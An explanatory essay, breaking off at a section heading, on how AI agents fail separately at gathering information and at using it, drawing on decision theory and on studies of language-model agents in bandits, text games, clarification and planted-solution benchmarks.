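# Producing Useful Information and Using It: How Agents Fail at Each Separately

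## The two steps, and how a loss divides between them

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot in a kitchen, or a person placing a bet. When an agent lacks a fact on which the right action depends, it has two jobs. It has to produce the information, which means creating it or making it accessible by exploring, searching, asking, testing or writing notes. It also has to use the information, which means making some later decision differently, and better, because of it. Either job can go badly while the other goes well. A doctor can order the right blood test and then prescribe what she would have prescribed anyway, or she can reason correctly from a test that could never have settled the diagnosis. The patient stays ill in both cases, so the outcome alone doesn't show which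 job went badly.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects over a task. Because chance usually affects the return, researchers compare expected returns, which are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The standard small test problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options whose average payoffs it does not know. The agent can explore, which means acting to learn something, or exploit, which means acting to get the most reward given what it already knows.

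Exploration and exploitation usually appear together as a trade-off. Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, describe it as a tension between gaining new information to improve future returns and using present information to improve present ones. This trade-off concerns when to do each, as when a diner who has tried six restaurants in a new town wonders whether to try a seventh or go back to the best so far. How well an agent does each is a separate question. The diner may divide his evenings perfectly between new and familiar restaurants and still eat badly because he only tries places on one street, or because he forgets which ones he liked.

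Language-model agents have the same two jobs. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop where it reasons in text, takes an action through a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads the result. The reasoning it writes before naming an action is called its rationale.

### From a fact to an action

Suppose such an agent has to repair a program that crashes on some inputs. It produces information by running the program on a suspicious input and getting an error message. To use that information, it has to do three things. It has to notice the message, which may sit among several hundred lines of other output, conclude from it that, say, the program divides by zero when a list is empty, and act on that conclusion by editing the function that does the division rather than the one it had already planned to edit.

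The agent can fail at any point along this path, and the program still crashes. The rationale partly shows what happened in the middle. If the agent correctly blames the empty list in its rationale but then edits a different part of the code, its action does not follow from its stated conclusion, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. A robot that learned without language leaves no rationale, so an observer has to infer from its behaviour where it failed.

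Information can also go through other steps between being produced and being used. The agent may save its finding in a file and read the file the next day, or hand the finding to a second agent that does the editing. The economist Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, treated such arrangements as chains of processing links, each with its own costs, delays and chances of error. His shortest chain has two links, an inquiry that turns events into observations and a decision rule that turns observations into actions. Communication engineers had concentrated on the links that can come between these two, such as storing, encoding, transmitting and decoding, while statisticians had concentrated on the two ends. The two-link chain is enough to show how a loss divides between producing information and using it.

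### Dividing the loss

To measure the two failures separately, we have to write the return as a function of two policies. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* for agents that train on many related problems so they can learn a new one quickly. The agent first gets an exploration episode in an unfamiliar environment, where only the information it gathers counts, and then one or more exploitation episodes, where its score counts. In their running example, a robot in a new kitchen looks for the ingredients and then cooks.

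Let p be the policy that gathers information and u the policy that decides what to do with it. Then J(p, u) is the expected return when p gathers and u decides. Written out in the manner of Liu and colleagues,

J(p, u) = E[ V_u(τ; μ) ],

where μ is the problem that the agent happens to face, τ is the record of what p did and saw while exploring, and V_u(τ; μ) is the expected return of u on that problem when it has that record to go on. The average E runs over problems and over the records that p produces. One neural network may play both parts. The definition requires only that one can imagine replacing the gatherer while keeping the decider, and the other way round.

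Call the best possible pair p\* and u\*. The agent's total loss is J(p\*, u\*) − J(p, u). To divide it, one inserts a quantity in the middle: the most that any decision-maker could have earned from the information p actually gathered, or max over u′ of J(p, u′). This gives

J(p\*, u\*) − J(p, u) = [J(p\*, u\*) − max over u′ of J(p, u′)] + [max over u′ of J(p, u′) − J(p, u)].

The first bracket is the production shortfall, the return lost because the information gathered would not have been enough even for an ideal decision-maker. The second is the use shortfall, the return lost because the agent made worse decisions than an ideal decision-maker would have made with the same information. Neither can be negative, and their sum equals the loss.

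The ideal decision-maker knows what kinds of problem occur, how often, and what each observation indicates about them. It does not know the answer to the problem at hand, since it would then have no need to gather information. An agent that acts with full confidence on its own beliefs can fall short of this ideal. Fang and Levinthal simulated agents that moved among 1,024 states, only two of which gave any reward, and that learned from repeated trials to estimate the value of each move. Always taking the move with the highest estimate could bring less reward, even in the short run, than favouring high estimates without always following them. They attribute this to the agents' partial picture of the problem, which makes it a mistake to exploit that picture fully. The maximum over u′ therefore depends on what would actually bring the most reward, whatever the agent believes.

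In a small example, one of ten doors hides a prize worth 1, and the prize moves to a random door every round. One of ten levers lights a lamp over the right door, and the other nine do nothing. The live lever is the same in every round, so an agent can learn from experience which one it is. Each round the agent pulls one lever and then opens one door. (Liu and colleagues analysed a bandit with nearly this structure, in which one exploratory action reveals which problem the agent is in and every other action reveals nothing.) The best pair of choices is to pull the live lever and open the lit door, which earns 1 every round.

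| Agent | Return | Production shortfall | Use shortfall | Return after fixing only the lever | Return after fixing only the door choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls a dead lever, would follow the lamp | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pulls the live lever, opens a random door | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pulls the live lever, follows the lamp half the time | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Pulls a dead lever, opens a random door | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

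An agent that pulls a dead lever but would follow the lamp has to guess, and one guess in ten succeeds, so it earns 0.1 on average. No decision-maker could do better without a lit lamp, so the whole loss of 0.9 is production shortfall. An agent that pulls the live lever and then opens a door at random also earns 0.1. An ideal decision-maker looking at the same lit lamp would have earned 1, so the whole loss of 0.9 is use shortfall. The two agents would rank equally by score, but training that fixes one would not help the other. The agent that follows the lamp half the time and guesses otherwise earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55.

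Fixing only one fault does not help an agent that has both. If it learns only to pull the live lever, the lamp comes on but the agent ignores it, and the return stays at 0.1. The return is also 0.1 if it learns only to follow lamps, because no lamp is lit for it to follow. An engineer who tested the repairs one at a time would discard both, though together they raise the return to 1. The unrepaired agent's measured use shortfall is zero, because with no lamp lit a random door is as good as any other. The zero is not evidence of skill at using information, since the agent had none to use.

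A formula covers all four agents and everything between them. If an agent pulls the live lever with probability q, and follows a lit lamp with probability r, then

J = 0.1 + 0.9 × q × r.

The production shortfall is 0.9 × (1 − q), and the use shortfall is 0.9 × q × (1 − r). Because q and r multiply, the gain from improving one is proportional to the other. The division of the loss is partly arbitrary. An agent that is equally unreliable at both steps, with q = r = ½, earns 0.325, but its production shortfall is 0.45 and its use shortfall is only 0.225. They differ because the production shortfall is calculated as if the agent always used information perfectly, while the use shortfall is calculated from the information it actually gathered.

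One could also divide the loss in the opposite order, by giving the agent's decider the best possible information and measuring how much it wastes. For this agent the two numbers then swap, and for the agent with both faults the entire 0.9 becomes a loss in use. I see no mathematical reason to call either order the true one. The order used here has the advantage of starting from what the agent actually found and measuring how well anyone could have done with it. However, it can't show how well an agent would use information if the agent found none.

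We can count storage as part of production. Suppose the agent writes down the number of the lit door and the next day opens a door using only the note, but writes the wrong number on one note in five. An ideal reader of the notes earns 0.8, so the missing 0.2 is a production shortfall, and any further loss comes from how the agent uses the notes. Marschak gives a theorem about such losses that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. Garbling an observation can never raise its value to someone who makes the best use of what they receive, so copying can preserve information but cannot add any.

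### What a piece of information is worth

The middle quantity in the division resembles an older concept from decision analysis, the value of information. Ronald Howard defined it in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the true value of an uncertain quantity before a decision. The value of the information is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it, assuming the decision-maker chooses optimally in both cases. An experiment that only reduces the same uncertainty can't be worth more than that, so no one should pay more for it. In the ten-door game, the lamp is worth 0.9 because it raises the best achievable return from 0.1 to 1, while a dead lever is worth nothing. An agent's production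 shortfall is the value of the best information it could have gathered minus the value of what it did gather.

Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company wins if it bids below its rivals, and then earns its bid minus its cost. With no further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. If it learned its own cost, it would bid 1 plus half that cost and expect 28/96, a gain of 1/96. If it learned the lowest rival bid instead, it would bid just below that whenever the rival bid exceeded ½, the company's expected cost, and otherwise stay out. It would then expect 54/96, a gain of 27/96. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though its range is only twice as wide. Howard's explanation is that the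 company can do more with the rival bid, because knowing it lets the company control whether it gets the contract. Knowing both quantities is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

A large amount of information is therefore not necessarily useful. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures the amount of information using only probabilities. By that measure, as Howard remarked, losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper would be equally informative if they were equally likely. An agent that fills its memory with surprising facts about the wallpaper has produced a lot of information in Shannon's sense, but none of it is useful.

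All these values depend on someone making the best use of the information. Marschak defined the value of an inquiry as the maximum expected benefit over all decision rules, and he noted that this excludes hired deciders, human or machine, who follow a worse rule or make random errors. The use shortfall accounts for such deciders. If a company buys the rival bid from the clairvoyant but keeps bidding 5/4, it still expects 27/96 and gains none of the additional 27/96 that the information was worth.

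### When free evidence helps, and when it hurts

Philosophers found it surprisingly hard to explain why free information is worth having. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell (2024) traces the answers in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The best known is a three-page note from 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. He proved that a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility, and who can make a free observation before choosing, expects to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing at once. The decision-maker expects to do strictly better unless the same acts would be best whatever the observation showed.

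The proof is short enough to give. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis Hᵢ, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. The observation has possible outcomes Eₖ. A decision-maker who looks first picks the best act for each outcome separately, and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

A decision-maker who chooses at once picks a single act for all outcomes, and expects

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

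The two expressions contain the same terms and differ only in whether we maximize before or after summing over outcomes. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, because an agent that can choose a different act for each outcome can also choose the same act every time. In the ten-door game, each of the ten lamps lights with probability 0.1, and a different door pays 1 for each lamp. The informed agent collects all ten terms of 0.1, for an expected payoff of 1, while an agent that must choose its door in advance collects only one term, for an expected payoff of 0.1.

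Ramsey (1990) proved an equivalent result before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note written before his death in 1930 that Brian Skyrms found among his papers in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Good added a remark that bears directly on the use of information. The theorem concerns evidence that one might collect, whereas Ayer's puzzle concerned evidence that one already has. Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record and that consulting a record is itself an observation. So an ideal agent never expects to lose by rereading its own notes, if rereading uses no resources.

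The theorem holds for expected returns, so a true clue may still mislead in a particular case. Making the observation must not itself make the agent worse off in any way it cares about, or change the facts on which the success of its acts depends. The agent must also revise its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule, which sets its new probability for a hypothesis to its old probability for that hypothesis given the evidence. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, loosened this last condition and extended the result to agents who are not certain what they have observed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion false and looks for the problem in the presuppositions of the proof. For agents that use information badly, the most important presupposition is that they will revise their beliefs correctly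 and then choose the best act.

If an agent doesn't use information well, even free, perfectly accurate information can do harm. For example, an agent might have learned to treat a lamp over a door as a warning to avoid it. This agent earns 0.1 by guessing when the lever is dead, but 0 when the lever is live, because it then avoids the one door it should open.

Trusting information too much can cause losses, just as trusting it too little can. Suppose the prize is behind door 1 in 60 per cent of rounds and is otherwise equally likely to be behind any of the other nine doors. An agent that knows this and has no lamp opens door 1 and earns 0.6. Suppose it then gets a free but faulty lamp, which lights over the right door half the time and over a random wrong door the other half. An agent that always follows the lamp earns only 0.5. The ideal decision-maker keeps opening door 1 and still earns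 0.6, because the prize is more likely to be there even when the lamp lights over door 7. The chance that the prize is behind door 1 and the lamp wrongly lights over door 7 is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.033, while the chance that the prize is behind door 7 and the lamp correctly lights there is about 0.022. Marschak would class this lamp as a useless inquiry, one whose value equals that of no information, although what it shows is statistically related to the prize. The agent that follows the lamp has a use shortfall of 0.1, all of it from acting on a signal it should have ignored. In one inventory study, some real agents also did worse than a rule that ignores all symptoms.

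An agent that understands its own weakness may then have good reason to stay ignorant. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization, and that an agent without that certainty can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. The agent that shuns lit doors is an extreme case, because it is better off leaving the live lever alone.

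If pulling the live lever in the original ten-door example carries a charge of 0.3, the ideal agent pays and nets 0.7. An agent that follows lamps only a quarter of the time would earn 0.1 + 0.9 × ¼ = 0.325 with the lamp, or 0.025 after paying for it. Guessing without the lamp earns 0.1, so this agent is right not to pay. The division still records a production shortfall of 0.6 and a use shortfall of zero, although the agent's only fault is in how it uses lamps. The division shows at which step the return was lost, but not why. An agent that gathers nothing may be responding sensibly to a decider that would waste whatever it gathered. Training that rewards only the final score can get stuck in the same way, because improving one step may not raise the score until the other improves too.

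## Failing to produce information the agent could have used

Agents in experiments fail to produce useful information in three ways. Some gather too little, some gather plenty that is new to them but irrelevant to their decisions, and some recognise that they need to ask somebody a question but don't ask it. The best way to test whether an agent would have used the missing information well is to supply it, or force the agent to collect it, and change nothing else. If the return then rises, the agent could already use the information.

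### Gathering too little

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandit problems. The prompt described the model as being in a room with coloured buttons, and listed its earlier choices and their rewards. The model reasoned briefly in text, then pressed a button. Each button's rewards varied around an average between 0 and 1.

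The researchers ran 64 such bandits for 50 steps each and measured action coverage, the share of options the model tried at least once. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40 per cent of them, and the 9B and 27B models 65 per cent. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45 per cent. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three covered about 25 per cent of ten buttons. Coverage stopped growing after about ten of the 50 steps. Pressing ten buttons at random would also cover about 65 per cent of them after ten presses, but more than 99 per cent after fifty. The models settle on the best of the few options they have seen, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness.

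They compared the models with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit rule that adds a bonus to each option's average reward. The bonus shrinks the more an option is tried. In the version they wrote out as training examples, it is √(1/n) after n tries. An option that paid 0.6 on its only try scores 1.6, while one that has averaged 0.8 over four tries scores 1.3, so the rule picks the first. An untried option has an infinite score, so UCB tries every option once before repeating any.

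To see whether the models could use more information, the researchers made them try all ten buttons at the start and then let them choose freely. Of the seven exploration mechanisms they compared, this one improved performance most, and the 27B model came close to UCB. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the models choose well once they have enough information. That seems right for the 27B model, although in another test it often failed to act on its own correct calculations. The conclusion is less well supported for the 2B model, which tended to ignore the rewards it had seen and repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history.

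Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had already found poor exploration in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits with many different prompts. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 had a "suffix failure" in more than 60 per cent of runs, meaning that from some point on it never chose the best option again. The only set-up that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with written reasoning and an externally computed summary of its history. The summary added no new information, so the improvement suggests that part of the problem was that GPT-4 had trouble reading its history well enough to see what was still worth trying. Telling the model to explore can also help. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models often committed to a poor option when the prompt did not mention exploration, and did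 much better when it did.

Later models can do better, at least on small problems. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three newer models a bandit with three options, named with either random strings such as "f4tjo5" or meaningful words. With random strings, the models tended to explore about as much as UCB. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also matched its regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option), but OLMo-3.1 32B did not. The prompt was based on the best one Krishnamurthy and colleagues had found and included a summary of average rewards, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the models.

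Meaningful option names can reduce exploration. With the worst-paying option labelled "Highest" and the best labelled "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose from 0.16 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 always choosing the worst. Each option paid the same amount every time, so trying each one once would have revealed the best. Qwen3-32B learned from rewards when the names were neutral, but here it followed the labels instead of testing them. Negative rewards made the models explore far more than positive ones did. Austin and colleagues suggest that a model judges a reward against the scale it expects from its training text, so that any positive number looks good enough. Names also affected exploration in the Gemma experiments, where replacing colours with numbers raised the 27B model's coverage to almost 90 per cent of ten options and 60 per cent of twenty.

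In a bandit problem, the agent knows its options from the start, but in most environments it also has to discover what is there. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called Task2Quiz. An agent first carries out a set of tasks in a text game, such as fetching a key from another room. The tasks are chosen so that together they take the agent through every reachable room and involve every important object. The agent then takes a quiz on where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and what state objects are in. The benchmark has 224 tasks and 1,967 questions across 30 environments of 3 to 20 rooms each.

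The correct answers to the quiz depend on what the agent had a chance to see. For example, an agent can learn that a box is locked only by trying to open it, so if it never tried, the correct answer to a question about the lock is "non-answerable". The table gives results, in per cent, for agents that kept their full history in view.

| Model | Tasks completed | Location questions | Key-matching questions | Object-state questions | Whole quiz |
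|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 49.4 | 27.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 63.4 | 44.3 | 43.7 | 58.6 |

Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is exploration rather than retrieval from memory. The agents did best on questions about location, which they could answer by glancing into a room, and worst on questions about the state of objects, which they could learn only by interacting with them. Adding a memory system did not reliably help. For GLM-4.6, all three systems they tested lowered both the task score and the quiz score. The researchers say that agents rarely open a box the task does not mention because developers optimise them to finish tasks in as few steps as possible.

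The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. An agent that explores little gets more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable", and it can earn credit by saying so. This may be why Qwen3-32B got the highest quiz score even though it completed the fewest tasks. The researchers' breakdown shows that agents often earned credit this way on questions about directions and connections. On questions about the state of objects, agents also did badly when they had seen the evidence, and more exploration would not have fixed that. The researchers also didn't make any agent explore more and then retake the quiz, so the test doesn't show that the agents were able to use the information they had.

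In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) did make such a change. They examined 142 failed runs by agents doing office-like work and traced each to the first step that went wrong. Depending on the model, between 27 and 30 per cent were failures to gather something the task required. Most failures in a set of medical tasks were of this kind. The tool that fetched a patient's records returned only some of them by default, and the agent often went ahead without realising there were more.

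The researchers changed the tool to report how many records existed and how many the agent had already received. They also made other improvements to the environment but did not change the model. In 30 medical tasks with GPT-4.1, failures to find the necessary data fell from ten to none. Total failures fell from eleven to five, four of them because the agent now ran out of its allowance of text or turns. So the agent could do at least six more of the tasks once it could see that records were missing. The researchers had developed their changes on these same tasks, so the gain may not be as large on new ones.

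### Gathering what is new but irrelevant

Rewarding an agent for finding something new can make it explore. When Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma models on bandits and gave them an extra reward of 1 for each untried button they pressed, coverage rose from 50 to 70 per cent and regret fell. This works in a bandit because any untried button might be the best one, but in a larger world most new things have no effect on what the agent should do.

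A curiosity reward applies the idea to environments with too many states to list. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and gets a reward when its prediction is wrong. Familiar places become predictable and stop giving reward, so the agent moves on. Researchers introduced such rewards for tasks where the real reward is so rare that an agent acting at random might never find it.

A curious agent can get stuck on things that stay unpredictable however long it watches. Suppose the ten-door game has an eleventh lever, which shows a random number between 1 and 1,000 on a screen. The number has nothing to do with the prize. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A dead lever yields 0 bits because nothing happens. The live lever yields log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, because any of ten lamps may light. The screen yields log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits. If there were no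 screen, curiosity would lead the agent to the live lever, as its designer hoped. Instead, the agent watches numbers for ever and finds the prize one time in ten. Its production shortfall is 0.9, though it has gathered three times as many bits as an agent that watches the lamps.

Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the picture unpredictably. With the television on, agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though some eventually succeeded. The faster learning with the television off suggests that this kind of agent could use what it found in the maze when nothing distracted it. However, the same learner did both the exploring and the goal-seeking, so the experiment did not test use separately.

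Another 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. The agent learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialised neural network that processes the observation it already has, instead of predicting the next observation. That output is deterministic, so an unpredictable future no longer provides endless reward by itself. However, the bonus still measures only unfamiliarity. Ignoring everything unpredictable would not help either, because the useful lamp in the ten-door game is as random as the useless screen, though it has fewer outcomes. The lamp is worth looking at because it indicates which door to open, and no measure of novelty takes that into account.

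### Recognising the need and not asking

Often the quickest way to get information is to ask the person who has it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) studied whether language models ask for clarification when a question has several meanings. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from an existing dataset, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Six of the models were from OpenAI, two were Claude models and two were Qwen models. Most were old by the time the study appeared.

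Each model was given each question twice, once to judge whether it was ambiguous and once only to answer it. A further model checked whether the answer contained a clarifying question. Without supporting documents, the models recognised between 15 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but asked a clarifying question for only 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of them. GPT-4o recognised 80 per cent and asked a clarifying question for 0.5 per cent. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked even fewer clarifying questions, and GPT-4o asked none for the ambiguous questions.

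The gap is large, but GPT-4o recognises ambiguity less well than these figures suggest. It also called 62 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous, so its average accuracy across the two kinds of question was 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The answering task also encouraged a direct answer, and no user was there to reply to a clarifying question.

For that last reason, the study does not show whether the models would have used a reply well. The dataset allows a rough estimate because it includes rewritten versions of the ambiguous questions, each with a single meaning. GPT-4.1 answered 55 per cent of these correctly without documents, so a reply that settled the meaning would often, but far from always, have led to a right answer.

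Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, behave similarly on mathematics. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) removed either a necessary fact or the question itself from well-posed problems. An everyday equivalent is asking how many tiles a living room needs while giving only its length. Five models asked for the missing information in about a quarter of cases, and in about half when the prompt told them they could ask. In roughly 20 per cent of the cases where a fact was missing and the model failed to ask, it had noted in its reasoning that it needed to ask. In one example, the model wrote out a suitable question in its reasoning but then gave a definite answer. This is a knowing-doing gap, but it is still a failure to produce information, because the model never asked for the missing fact and so the user never supplied it. The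 study did not test what the models would have done with a reply.

Training can make a model more likely to ask for missing information. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,800 examples, some with questions and some with solutions. On the easier of two problem sets, the trained model asked a question in 78 per cent of problems with a missing fact, 95 per cent of those with a missing goal, and only 4 per cent of complete problems. But it solved 73 per cent of the complete problems, against 98 per cent for the standard reasoning version of the same model, which had been trained much more on solving them.

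### Why agents have little incentive to gather

All three failures fit a simple account of incentives. An agent gives up time or reward when it gathers information, and benefits later, if at all. Trying a new button means giving up the reward that the best button it knows would have brought on that step, and opening an irrelevant-looking box uses up a step. Whoever trains the agent may never trace a later success back to the step that made it possible. A curiosity reward reverses the timing, because the agent is rewarded for novelty immediately and loses nothing at that moment if the novelty is useless.

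A model may get no credit at all for asking a clarifying question. Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings, a correct answer is worth 1, and the annoyance of having to reply to a clarifying question subtracts 0.2. Answering at once scores 0.5 on average, while asking first scores 0.8 if the model then answers correctly. But if a rater scores only the model's first response, a clarifying question scores 0 because it contains no answer, and training on those scores teaches the model to guess. Su and Cardie offer an explanation along these lines, though they did not train any models to test it.

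The bonus for untried buttons is better evidence, since rewarding Gemma immediately for gathering information changed its behaviour. Still, rewards for finishing quickly can't be the whole explanation. The Gemma models were already greedy before being trained on bandit tasks, and misleading labels reduced exploration without changing how much reward the models gave up by exploring.

### When gathering little is right

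One could reply that an agent which gathers little may be behaving sensibly, because information has a price and the agent may not have long to benefit from it. The Gemma experiments give this reply some force. Suppose each button always pays the same amount, and that amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A player tries n buttons and then presses the best of them for the rest of T steps. Each trial brings ½ on average, and the best of n payoffs averages n/(n + 1), so the player expects to earn

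n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1).

With twenty buttons and 50 steps, the best choice is to try nine, which earns 41.4, while trying all twenty earns 38.6. With 500 steps, it is better to try all twenty, which earns 467, against 446 for trying nine. Nine buttons out of twenty is 45 per cent, the same coverage that looked poor in the largest Gemma models. The match is partly luck, because the real rewards were noisy and a single press revealed less. But with twenty buttons, the 9B and 27B models did have lower regret than UCB after 50 steps. That is a better result for an agent that has only 50 steps, though Schmied and colleagues call it an artefact of the short run.

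Low coverage therefore doesn't prove that an agent produced too little information, because even the best possible gatherer gives something up with each trial and stops when further trials are no longer worth it. With ten buttons, the noise-free formula again favours trying nine, but trying only six or seven lowers the result by less than 1 out of 41. The models improved when the researchers forced them to try every button, which is better evidence of a real loss in this case.

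The reply is weaker when the missing information was easy to get and would have settled the matter. When an agent chooses among three options with fixed rewards, it needs only two extra tries to discover that a label is misleading. Fetching the remaining medical records raised the cost of running the agents on those tasks by 29 to 33 per cent, but without the records the agents often did the task wrong. It is harder to judge whether agents should ask users more questions, since each one takes up somebody's time. If GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would also do so for most of the clear ones. Users would benefit from being asked more only if the model also got better at telling when it needed to ask.

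## Finding useful information and passing over it

An agent can also read a useful fact and carry on as if it hadn't. This failure is hard to spot in ordinary tasks because an agent may read thousands of lines of output, and nobody knows which of them should have changed its plan. One way to detect it is to plant information that the researcher already knows is useful.

### Planting the solution

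Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions to tasks from three existing benchmarks, a method they call solution injection. Terminal-Bench consists of varied jobs on a Linux command line, SWE-Bench Verified of repairs to real faults in software projects, and AppWorld of everyday errands carried out through simulated apps. In the first two, the researchers put a working script called solution.sh in the folder where the agent starts. In AppWorld, they added a command called "solution" to the help page that lists the apps, with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

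They then measured two things. A run counts as a discovery if the agent executes a command whose output shows the planted file or command. It counts as an interaction if the agent goes on to open it, run it or otherwise refer to it in a command. Each agent attempted each task ten times. If c of n attempts at a task count as interactions, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from them is an interaction is

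1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The average of this over all tasks is interaction@k, and discovery@k has the same formula. For k = 1 it is simply the share of attempts. An agent that opened the file in four attempts out of ten has an interaction@1 of 0.4 and an interaction@5 of about 0.98, because only 6 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts leave out all four.

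The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The table gives discovery@1 and interaction@1 in per cent. The last column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1, which shows how often an agent that saw the solution did anything with it.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction given discovery |
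|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tuned Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Tuned Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
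| AppWorld | Tuned Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

The agents deserve no credit for the high discovery rate in AppWorld, since their instructions required them to open the help page before doing anything else. The Terminal-Bench instructions required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting on the task, so gpt-oss-120b was also disobeying its prompt when it left solution.sh unopened.

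With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b passed 55.9 per cent of Terminal-Bench attempts, compared with 44.5 per cent without it. On the other two benchmarks, where it rarely interacted with the solution, it gained only one to three percentage points.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that even under the best settings, agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. This holds for all three models on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench it holds only for gpt-oss-120b. GLM-4.7 and the tuned Command A followed up nearly two in three of their discoveries there. The models' behaviour also varied a lot between attempts. Over ten attempts, they interacted with the solution at least once in 80 to 93 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks, so on most tasks they could notice the file but did so unreliably.

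The measure is fairly crude because it searches the agent's commands for the solution's name. It would count a command that deletes solution.sh by name, but not one that prints every file in the folder and so shows the agent the solution without naming it.

Passing over the file could also be seen as a failure to produce information rather than a failure to use it. On Terminal-Bench, the agent has seen only a file name in a list, and opening the file to get its contents is another step of gathering information, much like opening a box in a text game. But the name is a strong clue, and an ideal decision-maker would use one command to follow it up. Counting the lapse as a failure of use therefore seems reasonable if the clue is the information in question. The AppWorld case is clearer, because the help page explicitly describes what the command returns.

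### What makes agents more likely to look

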